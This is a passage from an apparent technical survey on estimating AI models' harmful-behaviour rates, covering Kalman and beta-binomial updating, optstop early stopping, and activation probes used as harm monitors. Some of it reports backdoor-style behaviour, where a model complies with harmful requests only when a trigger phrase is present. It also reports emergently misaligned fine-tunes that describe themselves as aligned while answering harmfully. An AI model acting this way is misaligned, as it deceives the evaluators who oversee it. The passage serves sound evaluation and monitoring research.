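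But test results alone can't separate $x_t$ from $b$, so the developer needs another kind of measurement, such as people checking some of the judge's verdicts. With the error rates above, 200 checked answers at each of five checkpoints would reduce the uncertainty about the bias from 2 points to about 0.7. Further checks would keep reducing this uncertainty as long as the judge and the bias stay the same.

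In practice the bias also changes with the failure rate. The same judge would measure a true rate of 20% as 22%, so a rise of 10 points would look like 8.5. Comparisons between checkpoints are therefore more accurate than the individual scores, but only if the judge stays the same. If the developer switches judges, the new one should also judge some old answers, or a change in judging could look like a change in the model.

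Reusing the same 100 items at every checkpoint also shifts every result in the same direction, so the estimate's error stays around 3 points instead of falling to 2.1. Reused items are still better for detecting a change between two checkpoints.

### Detecting dangerous capabilities late

A test for dangerous capabilities can miss something a model is able to do, but it will rarely show a capability that the model lacks. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this by ranking tests on a single scale of danger and taking the highest level that any test detects as the estimate. The estimate can therefore be too low but never too high, whereas a Kalman filter assumes that errors are equally likely in both directions.

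In the simplest version, tests are equally sensitive at every level of danger. If the sensitivity is $s$ and the model's true level is a distance $d$ above a threshold, the tests detect the crossing with probability

$$1 - e^{-sd}.$$

With a sensitivity of 2, a model half a unit above the threshold has a 63% chance of being detected, and the estimate of its level is on average half a unit too low. If there are no tests between the threshold and the model's true level, the chance of detection is zero. Bova and colleagues simulated such gaps but did not run the tests on real models. They recommend dividing investment between tests near the current estimated frontier and tests for more severe dangers.

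*On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) uses data from the evaluation organisation METR on how long a person would take to do the tasks that AI systems can complete. This task length had doubled roughly every seven months, and the cost of running a task roughly doubled when its length doubled. Bova then simulated tests of future systems every three months from 2025 to 2030, dropping the hardest tasks first when the budget was too small.

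The simulations compared two ways of detecting when a system reached a 50% success rate on tasks about two weeks long. One fitted a curve relating success to task length, and worked well even under large budget cuts. The other added up success rates, giving harder tasks more weight. It worked well only with nearly the full budget, and otherwise detected the change late or not at all. However, the simulated systems followed the same type of curve that the first method fits, which gives it an advantage it might not have with real systems.

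The simulations also assume that the doubling time stays at Bova's seven months. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, less than half as long. A developer who schedules tests by the slower trend makes the same mistake as one who underestimates the drift in a Kalman filter.

### What CENTRY adds

CENTRY would track the risk of a deployed system from its inputs and actions, without access to its internals. Banerjee and Raju divide the risk into three slowly changing hidden quantities, for the system's data, hardware and model, and add another for its rapidly changing interactions. After each interaction, CENTRY updates its estimates of these quantities and converts the three for risk into ratings between 0 and 1. A high rating can trigger an intervention, such as blocking a data source or switching to a safer model. The full system uses neural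 networks to approximate the updates, and the Kalman filter is a special case that allows exact proofs.

Banerjee and Raju's example is an assistant that gives clinicians information about medicines. Without citing a source, it confidently answers that a combination of two drugs needs no special monitoring. CENTRY gives the data a risk rating of 0.977, above the limit of 0.3, so it blocks an unreliable source and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant can give a confident answer. The predicted rating then drops to 0.02, but CENTRY calculates this drop entirely from an assumed equation for the intervention's effect, before the assistant has given another answer. Banerjee and Raju state that the numbers are illustrative and that they have not yet tested CENTRY on large AI systems or benchmark datasets.

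Separating the three sources of risk may be harder than tracking the total. If bad data and a weak model produce the same kinds of answers, observing more answers can't show which one is responsible. The theorem on identifying the source therefore requires each source to affect the observed behaviour in a distinguishable way. Banerjee and Raju suggest testing this by changing one component at a time and checking that mainly that component's rating changes.

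A single failure rate is easier to check. A developer with full benchmark results for past checkpoints can give the filter a small random sample from each checkpoint in order and compare its estimates with the full scores. If the filter works as intended, about 95% of the full scores should fall within two calculated standard deviations of the estimates. The test should include checkpoints from just before and after a major retraining, where a wrong drift variance would cause the largest errors.

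## Yes-or-no behaviour and the limits of the Gaussian model

A Kalman filter treats a test result as the true failure rate plus normally distributed noise of known size, but real results are counts of yes-or-no answers. The difference hardly matters when a model fails 30% of a thousand items, but it can badly mislead an evaluator when a model fails 1% of a hundred items.

### Rates below zero and false certainty

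Suppose an evaluator's belief about a failure rate follows a normal distribution with a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Zero is one standard deviation below the mean, so 16% of the probability falls on negative failure rates, which are impossible. Cutting off the negative part and rescaling the rest raises the mean to 1.3% without any new evidence.

The error at the upper end is more dangerous. A beta distribution covers only rates between 0 and 1. With the same mean and standard deviation, it gives about a 5% chance that the rate is above 3%, and nearly a 2% chance that it is above 4%. The normal distribution gives chances of 2.3% and 0.1%.

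Evaluators also don't know the noise variance exactly. The obvious way to estimate it is to put the observed failure rate into $p(1-p)/n$, but this gives zero if the model fails none of 100 items. The filter's gain is then 1, so the new estimate is 0% with a variance of zero. After that, the gain for the same model is zero, so no later result can change the estimate, even 3 failures in 100 new items. The drift variance restores some uncertainty between checkpoints, but the filter still treats the earlier checkpoint as perfectly safe.

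Beta-binomial updating avoids both problems. The evaluator starts with a beta distribution whose two parameters, $a$ and $b$, act like counts of earlier failures and passes. After $s$ failures in $n$ items, the belief becomes

$$\text{Beta}(a+s,\; b+n-s), \qquad \text{mean} = \frac{a+s}{a+b+n}.$$

A uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, has $a = b = 1$. After no failures in 100 items, the posterior mean is about 1% and the 95% upper bound is 2.9%. If the model fails 3 of the next 100, the mean rises to 4/202, or 2.0%.

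The choice of prior matters most when failures are few. Starting from $a = b = 0.5$, another common neutral choice, would halve the mean after the first 100 items to 0.5% and lower the upper bound to 1.9%. If past models averaged 10% with a spread of 3 points, the matching prior has $a = 9.9$ and $b = 89.1$. This prior carries as much weight as 99 items, so 100 answers without a failure lower the estimate only to 5%.

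The update takes two additions. To track a model that changes between versions, the evaluator can shrink both parameters by the same factor before each test, which keeps the mean but widens the distribution. For example, halving parameters of 10 and 90 raises the standard deviation from 3.0 to 4.2 points. The main drawback is that a beta distribution describes a single rate, so there is no simple way to use correlations between benchmarks.

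### When the answers change the best plan

An item that a model passes 99% of the time gives about 1/25 as much Fisher information about ability as an equally discriminating item that it passes half the time (0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, compared with 0.25). The standard error of an estimated failure rate is still smaller in percentage points when the rate is low. For a random sample of 100 items, it is 5 points at a failure rate of 50% and 1 point at 1%, where it is as large as the rate itself.

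Since the noise depends on the failure rate, the best way to use the remaining items depends on the answers so far. Suppose an evaluator wants the average of two unrelated failure rates, A and B, and starts with a uniform prior for each. After 20 items of each kind, 40 items remain. A plan fixed in advance would split them equally, because nothing distinguished the two rates at the start. But if the model failed none of the A items and eight of the B items, the variance for B is 5.6 times the variance for A. The best split then gives about 37 of the 40 items to B. An equal split would need about 54 items to do as well.

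*State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (Corva, 2026) proves a related result for agents that choose actions partly to gain information. Earlier work showed that in a linear-Gaussian model with constant noise, where actions only shift the agent's state, every action gives the same amount of information. Corva keeps the model linear and the noise Gaussian, but lets the noise variance depend on the agent's position.

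In the simplest example, the agent can stay at position 0 or move to position 2, and its position has a variance of 2 before measurement. The noise variance is $1 + x^2$, which is 1 at position 0 and 5 at position 2. A measurement therefore reduces the variance to 0.67 if the agent stays, but only to 1.43 if it moves. Corva proves that, under mild conditions, no Kalman filter with noise variances fixed in advance can reproduce such an agent's beliefs.

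Evaluators usually can't change a model's failure rate, but Corva also shows that the effect doesn't require control over the state. The filter calculates the noise at its current estimate, which depends on the data, so different results lead to different uncertainty later. Corva does not study yes-or-no data, but the same thing happens if an evaluator sets the noise variance to $m(1-m)/n$, where $m$ is the predicted failure rate.

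In the worked Kalman update, the predicted rate was 10%, and a result of 16% moved the estimate to 13.5%. A result of 2% would have moved it to 5.3%. To bring the estimate's standard deviation down to 2.1 points at the next checkpoint, the evaluator would need about 140 items after the 16% result but only about 60 after the 2% result.

Calculating the noise from the predicted rate also prevents false certainty. With no failures in 100 items, the estimate becomes 4.1% instead of 0%. But its 95% interval runs from −0.4% to 8.6%, so it still includes impossible negative rates.

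A logistic link, which IRT also uses, keeps every rate between 0 and 1. The evaluator places the normal distribution on the log-odds of failure, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, and treats the number of failures as binomial. If the predicted log-odds have mean $m^-$ and variance $P^-$, an approximate normal posterior after $s$ failures in $n$ items has mean $m$ and variance $P$, where

$$m = m^- + P^-\big(s - n\,\sigma(m)\big), \qquad \frac{1}{P} = \frac{1}{P^-} + n\,\sigma(m)\big(1-\sigma(m)\big).$$

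Because $m$ appears on both sides of the first equation, a computer has to solve it by repeated approximation, usually in a few steps. In the same example, $m^-$ is −2.2 and $P^-$ is 0.16. After 100 items with no failures, the estimate is 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 2.7% to 8.5%.

This method can also track several correlated rates with little more computation than a Kalman filter. Its weakness is that the same drift in log-odds changes the failure rate by different amounts, depending on the starting rate. A typical change of 0.22 in the log-odds is about 2 percentage points at a failure rate of 10%, but only 0.2 points at 1%. A filter with this setting would respond slowly if a very safe model suddenly became unsafe.

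Choosing many measurements at once is much harder without the Gaussian model, which has an exact formula for the information in any set. *Nonlinear Bayesian optimal experimental design using logarithmic Sobolev inequalities* (Li, Belhadji and Marzouk, 2024) notes that the usual alternative is a nested simulation that needs many samples. Greedy selection has to repeat the simulation for every remaining candidate at every step, which is about 125,000 times to choose 25 items out of 5,000. The paper replaces the simulation with a bound that takes less computation, and reports better selections than with Gaussian approximations. However, the bound uses derivatives with respect to the measurements, so it doesn't directly apply to yes-or-no answers. Adaptive testing avoids most of this work by choosing one item at a time, since a single answer has only two possible results.

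Evaluators can sometimes avoid some of the noise by recording more than a pass or failure. In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, Takayama and Shimizu (2026) fit one logistic model to both yes-or-no results and the probabilities that language models give to correct answers. In their simulations, adding language models with recorded probabilities improved the item estimates more than adding ones with only yes-or-no results, but they had assumed that the probabilities were less noisy. When they combined real results from two leaderboards, they also found systematic shifts in ability between the two evaluation procedures, so the two kinds of data may not be interchangeable.

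### Behaviour that switches on

A Gaussian model predicts one behaviour from another using only their linear correlation, which can be zero even when the two are closely related. Suppose a third of models are too weak to carry out a harmful task, a third carry it out 30% of the time, and the most capable third always refuse. If the three groups score 20, 50 and 80 on a capability test, the correlation between capability and harm is zero, even though the score fully determines the harm rate. The formula for choosing benchmarks would therefore give the capability test no value for predicting harm.

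Thresholds have a similar effect. If a behaviour appears in only the most capable 1% of models, and capability is normally distributed, the correlation between the two is 0.27, so a linear fit on capability explains only 7% of the variation in the behaviour. There is a 37% chance that a random set of 100 calibration models contains none with the behaviour, in which case the estimated covariance is zero.

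Behaviour that depends on a trigger can be impossible to predict from items without the trigger. A model that complies with harmful requests only when they contain a certain phrase may answer everything else normally. The test has to include the phrase to reveal this, so a better distribution or a better choice of ordinary items will not help.

If a behaviour has two distinct regimes, a mixture describes it better than a single normal distribution. Suppose 95% of new versions fail 1% of items, while the other 5% have broken refusals and fail 20%. The table shows what an evaluator should conclude after 20 items.

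| Failures in 20 items | Probability that refusals are broken | Average estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 2% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 31% | 6.9% |
| 3 | 92% | 18.4% |

After two failures, the average estimate is 6.9%, but no version has a failure rate near that. A normal distribution with this mean would make 6.9% the most likely rate. The mixture shows that the evaluator needs more items to tell which regime the model is in. After no failures, more testing would add little.

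Each regime needs its own update, and the evaluator has to specify how common the regime is and how models behave in it. If none of the calibration models had broken refusals, the evaluator can only guess these numbers. If a model can switch regimes at any checkpoint, two regimes produce 1,024 possible histories after ten checkpoints, so the software has to merge or discard most of them.

A particle filter can represent almost any distribution with many guesses, called particles. At each checkpoint, the software moves every particle according to the assumed drift, which can include sudden jumps. It then weights each particle by the probability of the test result under that guess, and redraws the particles in proportion to their weights. Suppose four particles have failure rates of 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%, and the model fails 3 of 20 items. Their weights become 0.2%, 13%, 42% and 45%, which gives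 a weighted average failure rate of 13.8%.

For a single failure rate, a few thousand particles are usually enough, and processing them takes far less computation than generating the answers. The number needed grows quickly as hidden quantities are added. Covering ten values for each of eight abilities would take 100 million combinations. The estimates also vary randomly from run to run, and they will be wrong if no particle is near the true rate.

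### When a normal distribution is good enough

The Gaussian approximation is adequate when a test has many items, the failure rate is well away from 0 and 1, and changes are gradual. A common rule of thumb is that the expected numbers of failures and passes should both be at least ten. With 10 failures in 100 items, the normal 95% interval runs from 4.1% to 15.9%, while the beta posterior with a uniform prior gives 5.6% to 17.5%. With 100 failures in 1,000 items, the intervals are almost the same (8.1% to 11.9% and 8.3% to 12.0%).

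If a model fails 1% of the time, it takes 1,000 items to get ten failures on average, and measuring rates far below one in a thousand requires other methods. It also matters whether the failure rate changes gradually, because modelling drift with a normal distribution gives large jumps almost no probability. If the standard deviation of the change is 2 percentage points, a jump from 1% to 20% is 9.5 standard deviations.

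### optstop: stopping when the estimate is precise enough

An evaluator can also use the uncertainty in the estimated failure rate to decide when to stop testing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has released a tool for this called optstop, which Toby Pilditch describes in *Knowing When to Stop*. It is meant for evaluations that run each item several times because the AI model's answers vary. Optstop works through Inspect, AISI's evaluation software, which can skip items or repeats based on the results so far, as Inspect's *Early Stopping* explains.

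For items scored as pass or fail, optstop gives each item its own success rate $\theta_i$:

$$\theta_i = \sigma(\mu + \tau z_i), \qquad s_i \sim \text{Binomial}(n_i, \theta_i).$$

Here $s_i$ is the number of successes in $n_i$ runs of item $i$, $\mu$ is the log-odds of success on a typical item, $\tau$ measures how much the items differ, and each $z_i$ follows a standard normal distribution. The prior for $\mu$ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5, and the prior for $\tau$ is exponential with mean 1. The overall score is the average of the $\theta_i$. Items with few runs get estimates closer to those of the other items, so one lucky answer has less influence.

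The posterior has no exact formula, so optstop draws thousands of samples from it by simulation. Pilditch compared this model with a version that used beta distributions for the items. The two were about equally accurate, except that the beta version had slightly less bias when the true rate was exactly 0 or 1. But the beta version's simulation had 120 times as many numerical errors at middling rates, and over 9,000 times as many at exactly 0 or 1. To keep its calculations stable, optstop limits each $\theta_i$ to between 0.25% and 99.75%. Its estimate therefore can't fall below 0.25%, even if the true rate is 0.01%.

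The tool stops testing when the 97% credible interval, which should contain the score with 97% probability, is narrower than a chosen width (5 percentage points in the main tests). It also stops if the interval has practically stopped shrinking, which it checks by fitting a line to the most recent widths. Otherwise, the evaluation runs to its planned end. The same rules can stop repeats of a single item.

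The width rule stops earliest when the observed failure rate is close to 0% or 100%. With a plain beta-binomial model, a uniform prior and one answer per item, the interval would be narrow enough after 68 answers if the AI model never failed, and after about 1,900 if it failed half the time. But an AI model with a true failure rate of 3% has a one-in-eight chance of passing 68 items in a row.

Pilditch added a safeguard for rare successes, because even one success can matter on a test of dangerous capabilities. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the limit. The interval must therefore narrow to 1 point instead of 5, which in the plain beta-binomial example would raise the number of answers needed from 68 to 348. The rule about shrinking also becomes five times stricter.

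In simulated data with a success rate of 0.65%, optstop without the safeguard stopped after 120 trials and estimated 2.7%. With the safeguard, it stopped after 910 trials and estimated 0.8%. Pilditch had set the safeguard to apply below 10% in this test instead of the default 1%. The default safeguard might not have prevented the early stop, because the 2.7% estimate was above its limit.

The safeguard also works only for scores near zero. If a refusal benchmark counts safe answers as successes, a model that rarely gives dangerous answers scores near 100%, and the safeguard doesn't apply. An evaluator who wants this protection has to count unsafe answers as successes.

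### Where the savings came from

Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings by running every planned trial and recording where the tool would have stopped. Each setting had about 2,000 trials, with about 200 items run ten times each. The three pass-or-fail settings used mathematics, science and general knowledge questions. The other six used a writing benchmark and limited answer length to produce low, medium and high scores. None of the nine settings used a safety benchmark.

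| Scoring | Trials removed, average | Trials removed, range | Average change in score (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 73% | 59–84% | 0.6 |
| Ratings from 0 to 10 | 75% | 57–92% | 0.1 |
| Continuous scores | 95% | 93–97% | 1.1 |

These savings depend heavily on planning ten runs per item. The pass-or-fail settings needed 318 to 815 trials before stopping, but running every item once takes about 200, so an evaluator who had planned to do that would have saved nothing. The conference abstract of *Knowing When to Stop* calls the 200-item, ten-run design "representative", while the full paper more accurately calls it "illustrative".

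The benefit of optstop is that evaluators don't have to guess the right sample size beforehand, but the stopping rule doesn't make a sample of a given size more accurate. When Pilditch drew fixed samples with as many trials as optstop had used, their average estimates were within 1.7 points of the full result for pass-or-fail scoring and 0.3 points for continuous scoring.

### What "equivalent conclusions" means

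The paper claims that optstop reaches overall conclusions equivalent to those of the full run. To test this, Pilditch compared each item's average score before the stopping point with its average in the full run. A setting counted as equivalent if the 94% interval for the mean difference lay entirely within a chosen margin. The margin was 2 points for pass-or-fail and continuous scores, and 0.1 on the 0-to-10 scale for ratings.

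Six of the nine settings met this standard, and the other three were undecided. Two of those three were pass-or-fail settings. Both met the standard when the margin was 5 points, but one scored only about 5%, so the margin was about as large as the score.

Pilditch pooled all nine settings and found an average difference of 0.03 points, with a 97% interval from −0.2 to 0.3. This is strong evidence that stopping early doesn't shift scores in one direction on average. But errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, so a single evaluation could still be noticeably wrong. The pooled result is also weak evidence about yes-or-no behaviour, because the three pass-or-fail settings carry only about 5% of its weight, judging by the widths of their intervals. The pooled margin of 2 points is looser than the margin for ratings, which is 0.1 on a 10-point scale, or 1 point out of 100,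 although the paper describes the pooled margin as stricter.

Comparing scores only on items that both runs included also misses errors from the items optstop never ran. In the high-scoring continuous setting, optstop stopped after 100 of the 200 items. Scores on those 100 items differed by only 0.3 points between the shortened and full runs, but the overall scores differed by 2.2 points. AISI's blog post *Optimal stopping* therefore overstates the result when it says the savings came "without impacting score estimates".

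A related problem is that, in simulations with pass-or-fail items, the 94% credible intervals contained the true rate only about 80% of the time. This is probably because they describe the average over the items already tried and leave out the uncertainty about other items. Differences between items and randomness in the answers contributed equally to the error in these simulations, so leaving out the differences between items would by itself lower the coverage to about 82%.

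AISI recommends first trying optstop on completed evaluations, then running evaluations in full while recording where it would have stopped them, and only then letting it stop live runs. For safety tests, the evaluator should compare overall scores as well as scores on shared items, and include some models with very low failure rates.

### Stopping when the decision is clear

An evaluator may not need a precise estimate. In a different setting, Huang, Ma and Zhou (*Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers*) sample several answers to the same question and stop once the most common answer is clear enough. A safety evaluator could similarly stop once the failure rate is clearly above or below an acceptable limit.

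Suppose the limit is 5% and the evaluator starts with a uniform prior. If the model fails 8 of the first 20 items, the chance that its true failure rate is below 5% is less than one in a million. Narrowing the interval to 5 points would still take about 1,800 items. If the model never fails, the chance that its rate is above the limit falls below 5% after 58 items. An evaluator who stops after 20 items with 8 failures knows that the model is far over the limit, but has only a rough estimate of its failure rate, which could be 30% or 50%.

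## Using internal probes alongside test answers

Evaluators who run a model on their own hardware can record its activations as well as its answers. An internal probe turns the activations into a score for each item, even if nobody has judged the answer. Evaluators can use these scores to estimate the failure rate directly, correct the result of a small judged sample, or choose which items to run. Correcting a sample is the safest use because the estimate stays right on average even if the probe is poor.

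### Training and reading a probe

To train a probe, an evaluator runs a model on several hundred prompts, has a judge label each answer, and records the activations at one layer as a list of numbers $\mathbf{h}$. The usual probe is a logistic regression, as in *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026):

$$g = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b).$$

Training finds the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$ that make the labels most probable. Real models have thousands of activations per layer, but suppose there were only two, with weights of 1.5 and −0.5, and $b$ was −2. An answer with activations of 2 and 1 would get 3 − 0.5 − 2 = 0.5, which the logistic function turns into a score of 0.62.

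A simpler method subtracts the average activations on harmless answers from the average on harmful ones. The difference is a direction, and the score is how far a new answer's activations lie along it. If the direction represents a character trait, researchers sometimes call it a persona vector.

A probe saves the most work when the evaluator reads it before the model starts writing. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) trained linear probes on the last token of the prompt, usually with fewer than 1,000 examples. In one test, they told Llama 3.1 8B to refuse malicious requests. The probe made confident predictions for 83% of the prompts, and more than 90% of those predictions were right about whether the model would refuse. That accuracy is useful for an early warning, but if 10% of the predictions were wrong in the same direction, the estimated refusal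 rate would be off by about 8 percentage points. The probes also did worse when the model wrote longer answers.

Reading the activations while the model writes its answer removes only the need to judge the answer, but it can be more accurate. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026), probes that took the highest value over many tokens reached an average AUROC of 92.5%, compared with 72.0% for probes that used only the last token. AUROC is the chance that a random harmful example gets a higher score than a random harmless one, and guessing would give 50%.

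A probe's training labels must describe the model's answers, not just the prompts. A probe that only detects harmful requests would give nearly every HarmBench item a high score, whether or not the model complied.

### Estimating the failure rate from probe scores alone

A probe with a threshold makes two kinds of mistake, like the flawed judge in the earlier examples. If it flags a share $s$ of harmful answers and a share $a$ of harmless ones, and the true failure rate is $p$, the share of all answers that it flags is

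$$f = s\,p + a\,(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{f-a}{s-a}.$$

Suppose the true rate is 1%, and the probe flags 90% of harmful answers and 5% of harmless ones. It then flags 0.9 × 1% + 0.05 × 99% = 5.85% of all answers. The correction gives (5.85 − 5)/(90 − 5) = 1%, which matches the true rate.

The correction depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If that rate is 6% on the new model, the probe flags 6.84% of answers and the estimate becomes 2.2%, more than twice the truth. At a true failure rate of 20%, the same change would raise the estimate to only 20.9%. Direct estimation is therefore least reliable for models that rarely fail.

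Even with stable error rates, most flags are false alarms, which add noise. With 1,000 answers, the standard error of the corrected estimate is 0.87 percentage points, compared with 0.31 if a perfect judge labelled them all. About 11% of the time, the probe would flag fewer than 50 answers and the formula would give a negative failure rate.

Measuring the false-alarm rate precisely also takes many labels. The evaluator needs about 16,000 answers judged harmless to keep uncertainty in that rate from adding more than 0.2 points to the standard error. Judging about 2,500 of the new model's own answers would give the same precision without a probe. The calibration saves labels only if the evaluator can reuse it on many models, which requires the error rates to stay the same from one model to the next.

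### Correcting a small judged sample

Prediction-powered estimation avoids this assumption by judging some of the target model's own answers. The evaluator gets a probe score $g_j$ for all $N$ items, draws a random sample $S$ of $n$ items, and has the answers to these judged. The estimate is

$$\hat R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} g_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j\in S}(y_j - g_j).$$

The first term is the mean probe score, and the second is the probe's mean error on the judged items. Suppose the probe scores average 13% over the whole benchmark and 15% on 100 judged items, and the model fails 12 of them. The probe is 3 points too high on these items, so the estimate is 13 − 3 = 10%. This is lower than the sample's 12% failure rate because the sample happened to contain riskier items than the full benchmark.

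The estimate is unbiased for any probe that was not trained on the judged sample. AIPW and FAQ use the same kind of correction, with predictions that draw on past models' results.

The probe's benefit depends on the correlation $\rho$ between its scores and the judged results. If the evaluator multiplies every probe score by the constant that minimises the error, the estimate's variance is $1-\rho^2$ times the variance from the labels alone. At a correlation of 0.8, the evaluator therefore needs only 36% as many labels for the same precision. With 100 labels and a failure rate of 10%, that correlation reduces the standard error from 3 percentage points to 1.8. At a correlation of 0.3, the probe reduces the number of labels needed by only 9%.

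Good detection doesn't guarantee a high correlation. The table shows the same probe as before, with 90% detection and 5% false alarms, at different true failure rates.

| True failure rate | Share of answers flagged | Correlation with judged results | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.9% | 0.36 | 13% |
| 5% | 9.3% | 0.64 | 41% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 0.75 | 56% |
| 30% | 30.5% | 0.85 | 72% |

At a failure rate of 1%, most flagged answers are harmless, so a flag is only weak evidence of failure. Without the scaling constant, the evaluator would need nearly five times as many labels as with no probe for an equally precise estimate. The right constant is hard to find at that rate, because 100 judged answers contain only one failure on average. Using the probe's raw probability instead of a yes-or-no flag would usually raise the correlation, since a flag discards information.

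The same problem affects F1, a common measure of detection that combines the share of harmful answers found with the share of flags that are correct. This probe would have an F1 of 92% if half the answers were harmful and 26% if 1% were. In *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), probes on Llama 3.1 8B reached F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84% on three sets of harmful and harmless content. An evaluator can't tell from those scores how well the probes would estimate the failure rate of a model that rarely fails.

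### How many answers to judge

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, worked out how often to pay for an accurate judgement when a cheaper, less accurate one is available. Let $V$ be the variance of the accurate judgements and $D$ the average squared difference between the two kinds of judgement. If the cheap one costs $c_g$ and the accurate one $c_h$, the best share of answers to judge accurately is

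$$\pi = \sqrt{\frac{c_g}{c_h}\cdot\frac{D}{V-D}}.$$

Suppose the failure rate is 10%, so $V$ is 0.09, while $D$ is 0.03 and a probe score costs a hundredth as much as a judgement. The evaluator should then judge about 7% of the answers. Reaching a given precision this way costs 43% as much as reaching it by judging every answer. If $D$ is nearly as large as $V$ or larger, the evaluator should judge every answer and ignore the probe scores. This is the case for the yes-or-no flags at a failure rate of 1%, where $D$ is about five times $V$.

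The evaluator can also choose answers for judging more often when the probe is unsure about them, and use inverse-probability weights to keep the estimate unbiased. This helps most when the probe's scores are much more accurate on some answers than on others. Yes-or-no results limit the benefit, because if the scores are accurate on nearly all answers, little uncertainty is left to target.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested their rules on comparisons between answers from GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. A small language model made the cheap judgements, and a majority vote of ten judgements from a larger model served as the accurate result. The method that targeted uncertain answers needed about 40% of the usual budget to reach an RMSE of 5 points, but its settings came from comparisons between other models. When the researchers judged the first 200 examples in full to find the settings, the gains were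 smaller. A short safety test might have only 200 items in total.

These results concern language models used as judges, and a probe might be more or less accurate than they are. The theory also assumes an unlimited supply of new prompts. On a fixed benchmark, an evaluator would usually score every item with the probe and then judge as many answers as needed to reach the required precision.

### Transfer to other models

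In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) provide the best direct evidence on whether harm probes transfer. They trained six versions of Qwen 2.5 32B on narrow sets of bad examples, such as insecure code or risky financial advice. Such training can make a model harmful on unrelated topics, an effect called emergent misalignment. Each version answered 350 questions, and a language model rated how harmful the answers were.

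The researchers averaged each answer's activations over its tokens and trained a probe on each version. Each probe had an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.95 on answers from the version it was trained on. They also tested each probe on the other five versions, and the probes did better than chance in all 30 tests. The probes transferred best at layers 32 to 48.

The result is encouraging for a developer who monitors fine-tuned versions of one model, but this kind of transfer is easy. All six versions started from the same model, so their activations have the same layout. A model with a different architecture may have a different number of activations per layer, in which case the probe would not work on it. All the versions also answered the same 350 questions, so the probe may have succeeded partly by detecting which questions tend to draw harmful answers.

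The study also didn't estimate any version's failure rate from the probes, and AUROC can't show whether that would work. AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks answers within one model, and that ranking doesn't change if every score rises by the same amount. Suppose harmful and harmless scores follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, and the probe again has 90% detection and 5% false alarms. Its AUROC is 98%. If fine-tuning raises every score by half a standard deviation, the AUROC stays at 98%, but false alarms rise to 12.6%. At a true failure rate of 1%, an estimate corrected using the original detection and false alarm rates would be about 10%.

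A probe can also accurately predict something that has little to do with harm. Weckauff and colleagues trained other probes to predict whether a version would describe itself as misaligned. These probes had an AUROC above 0.9 from the eighth layer onwards but did not reliably predict harmful answers. The directions for self-description and harm were almost at right angles. When asked which of two AI systems it resembled, the version trained on bad security advice always chose the aligned one, yet for 97% of the questions, it gave at least one harmful answer in ten tries.

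An evaluator could instead try to predict a model's overall harm score from how far fine-tuning moved its average activations along a harm direction or persona vector. This might work even if the probe classifies single answers badly, because averaging over many answers removes much of the noise. But each model provides only one shift and one harm score, so the strength of the evidence depends on the number of models, not answers. With six models, an observed correlation of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.98.

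### What activations add to other signals

Even an accurate probe is of little use if the evaluator could get the same information from a model's answers. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, tested this on factual errors. They first predicted errors from everything they could learn without activations, including the prompt, the answer's text, its token probabilities, and its consistency with repeated answers. They then measured how much adding the activations improved the predictions.

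In one task, the models had to recall the standard identifiers of cybersecurity weaknesses and attack techniques, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained an invented identifier. The other task used multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. The table shows AUROC on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model and task | Without activations | Activations alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, recall | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
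| Llama 3.1 8B, recall | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |

Activations predicted errors best on the recall task, but they added almost nothing there because the other signals were already nearly perfect. They were less accurate on the multiple-choice task but added more. For Llama, the gain from adding activations fell from 0.060 to 0.039 when the other signals included the model's full written response, so comparing a probe with a weak alternative can exaggerate its value.

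The gains may differ for harmful behaviour, but there is some reason to doubt them there too. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) concludes that activation-based harm monitors do no better than the model's own behaviour at the same false-alarm rate.

For a safety benchmark, a probe's value depends on how much it adds to past models' results, which require no further testing once they exist. Suppose these results explain 60% of the variance in the target model's failures, and a probe with a correlation of 0.8 explains 64% on its own. If the two together explain 66%, adding the probe reduces the unexplained variance from 40% to 34%, which cuts the number of labels needed by only 15%.

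### Choosing items by their activations

RepCore, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning More from Less*, introduced, uses activations to build a fixed short test when only about ten calibration models are available. With so few models, many items have exactly the same pattern of passes and failures, so methods such as Anchor Points can't tell them apart. RepCore works in four steps:

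1. Record each calibration model's activations at the end of its answer to every item.
2. Train a neural network to compress these into 32 numbers per item, in a form that is comparable across models and predicts whether the answer was correct.
3. Average the 32 numbers over the calibration models, group similar items, and select the most central item in each group.
4. Run the target model on the selected items and use a regression to predict its results on the rest.

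The evaluator fits the regression to the target model's own answers, using the share of calibration models that passed each item as the only input. RepCore doesn't need the target model's activations, so it also works on commercial models that outsiders can't inspect.

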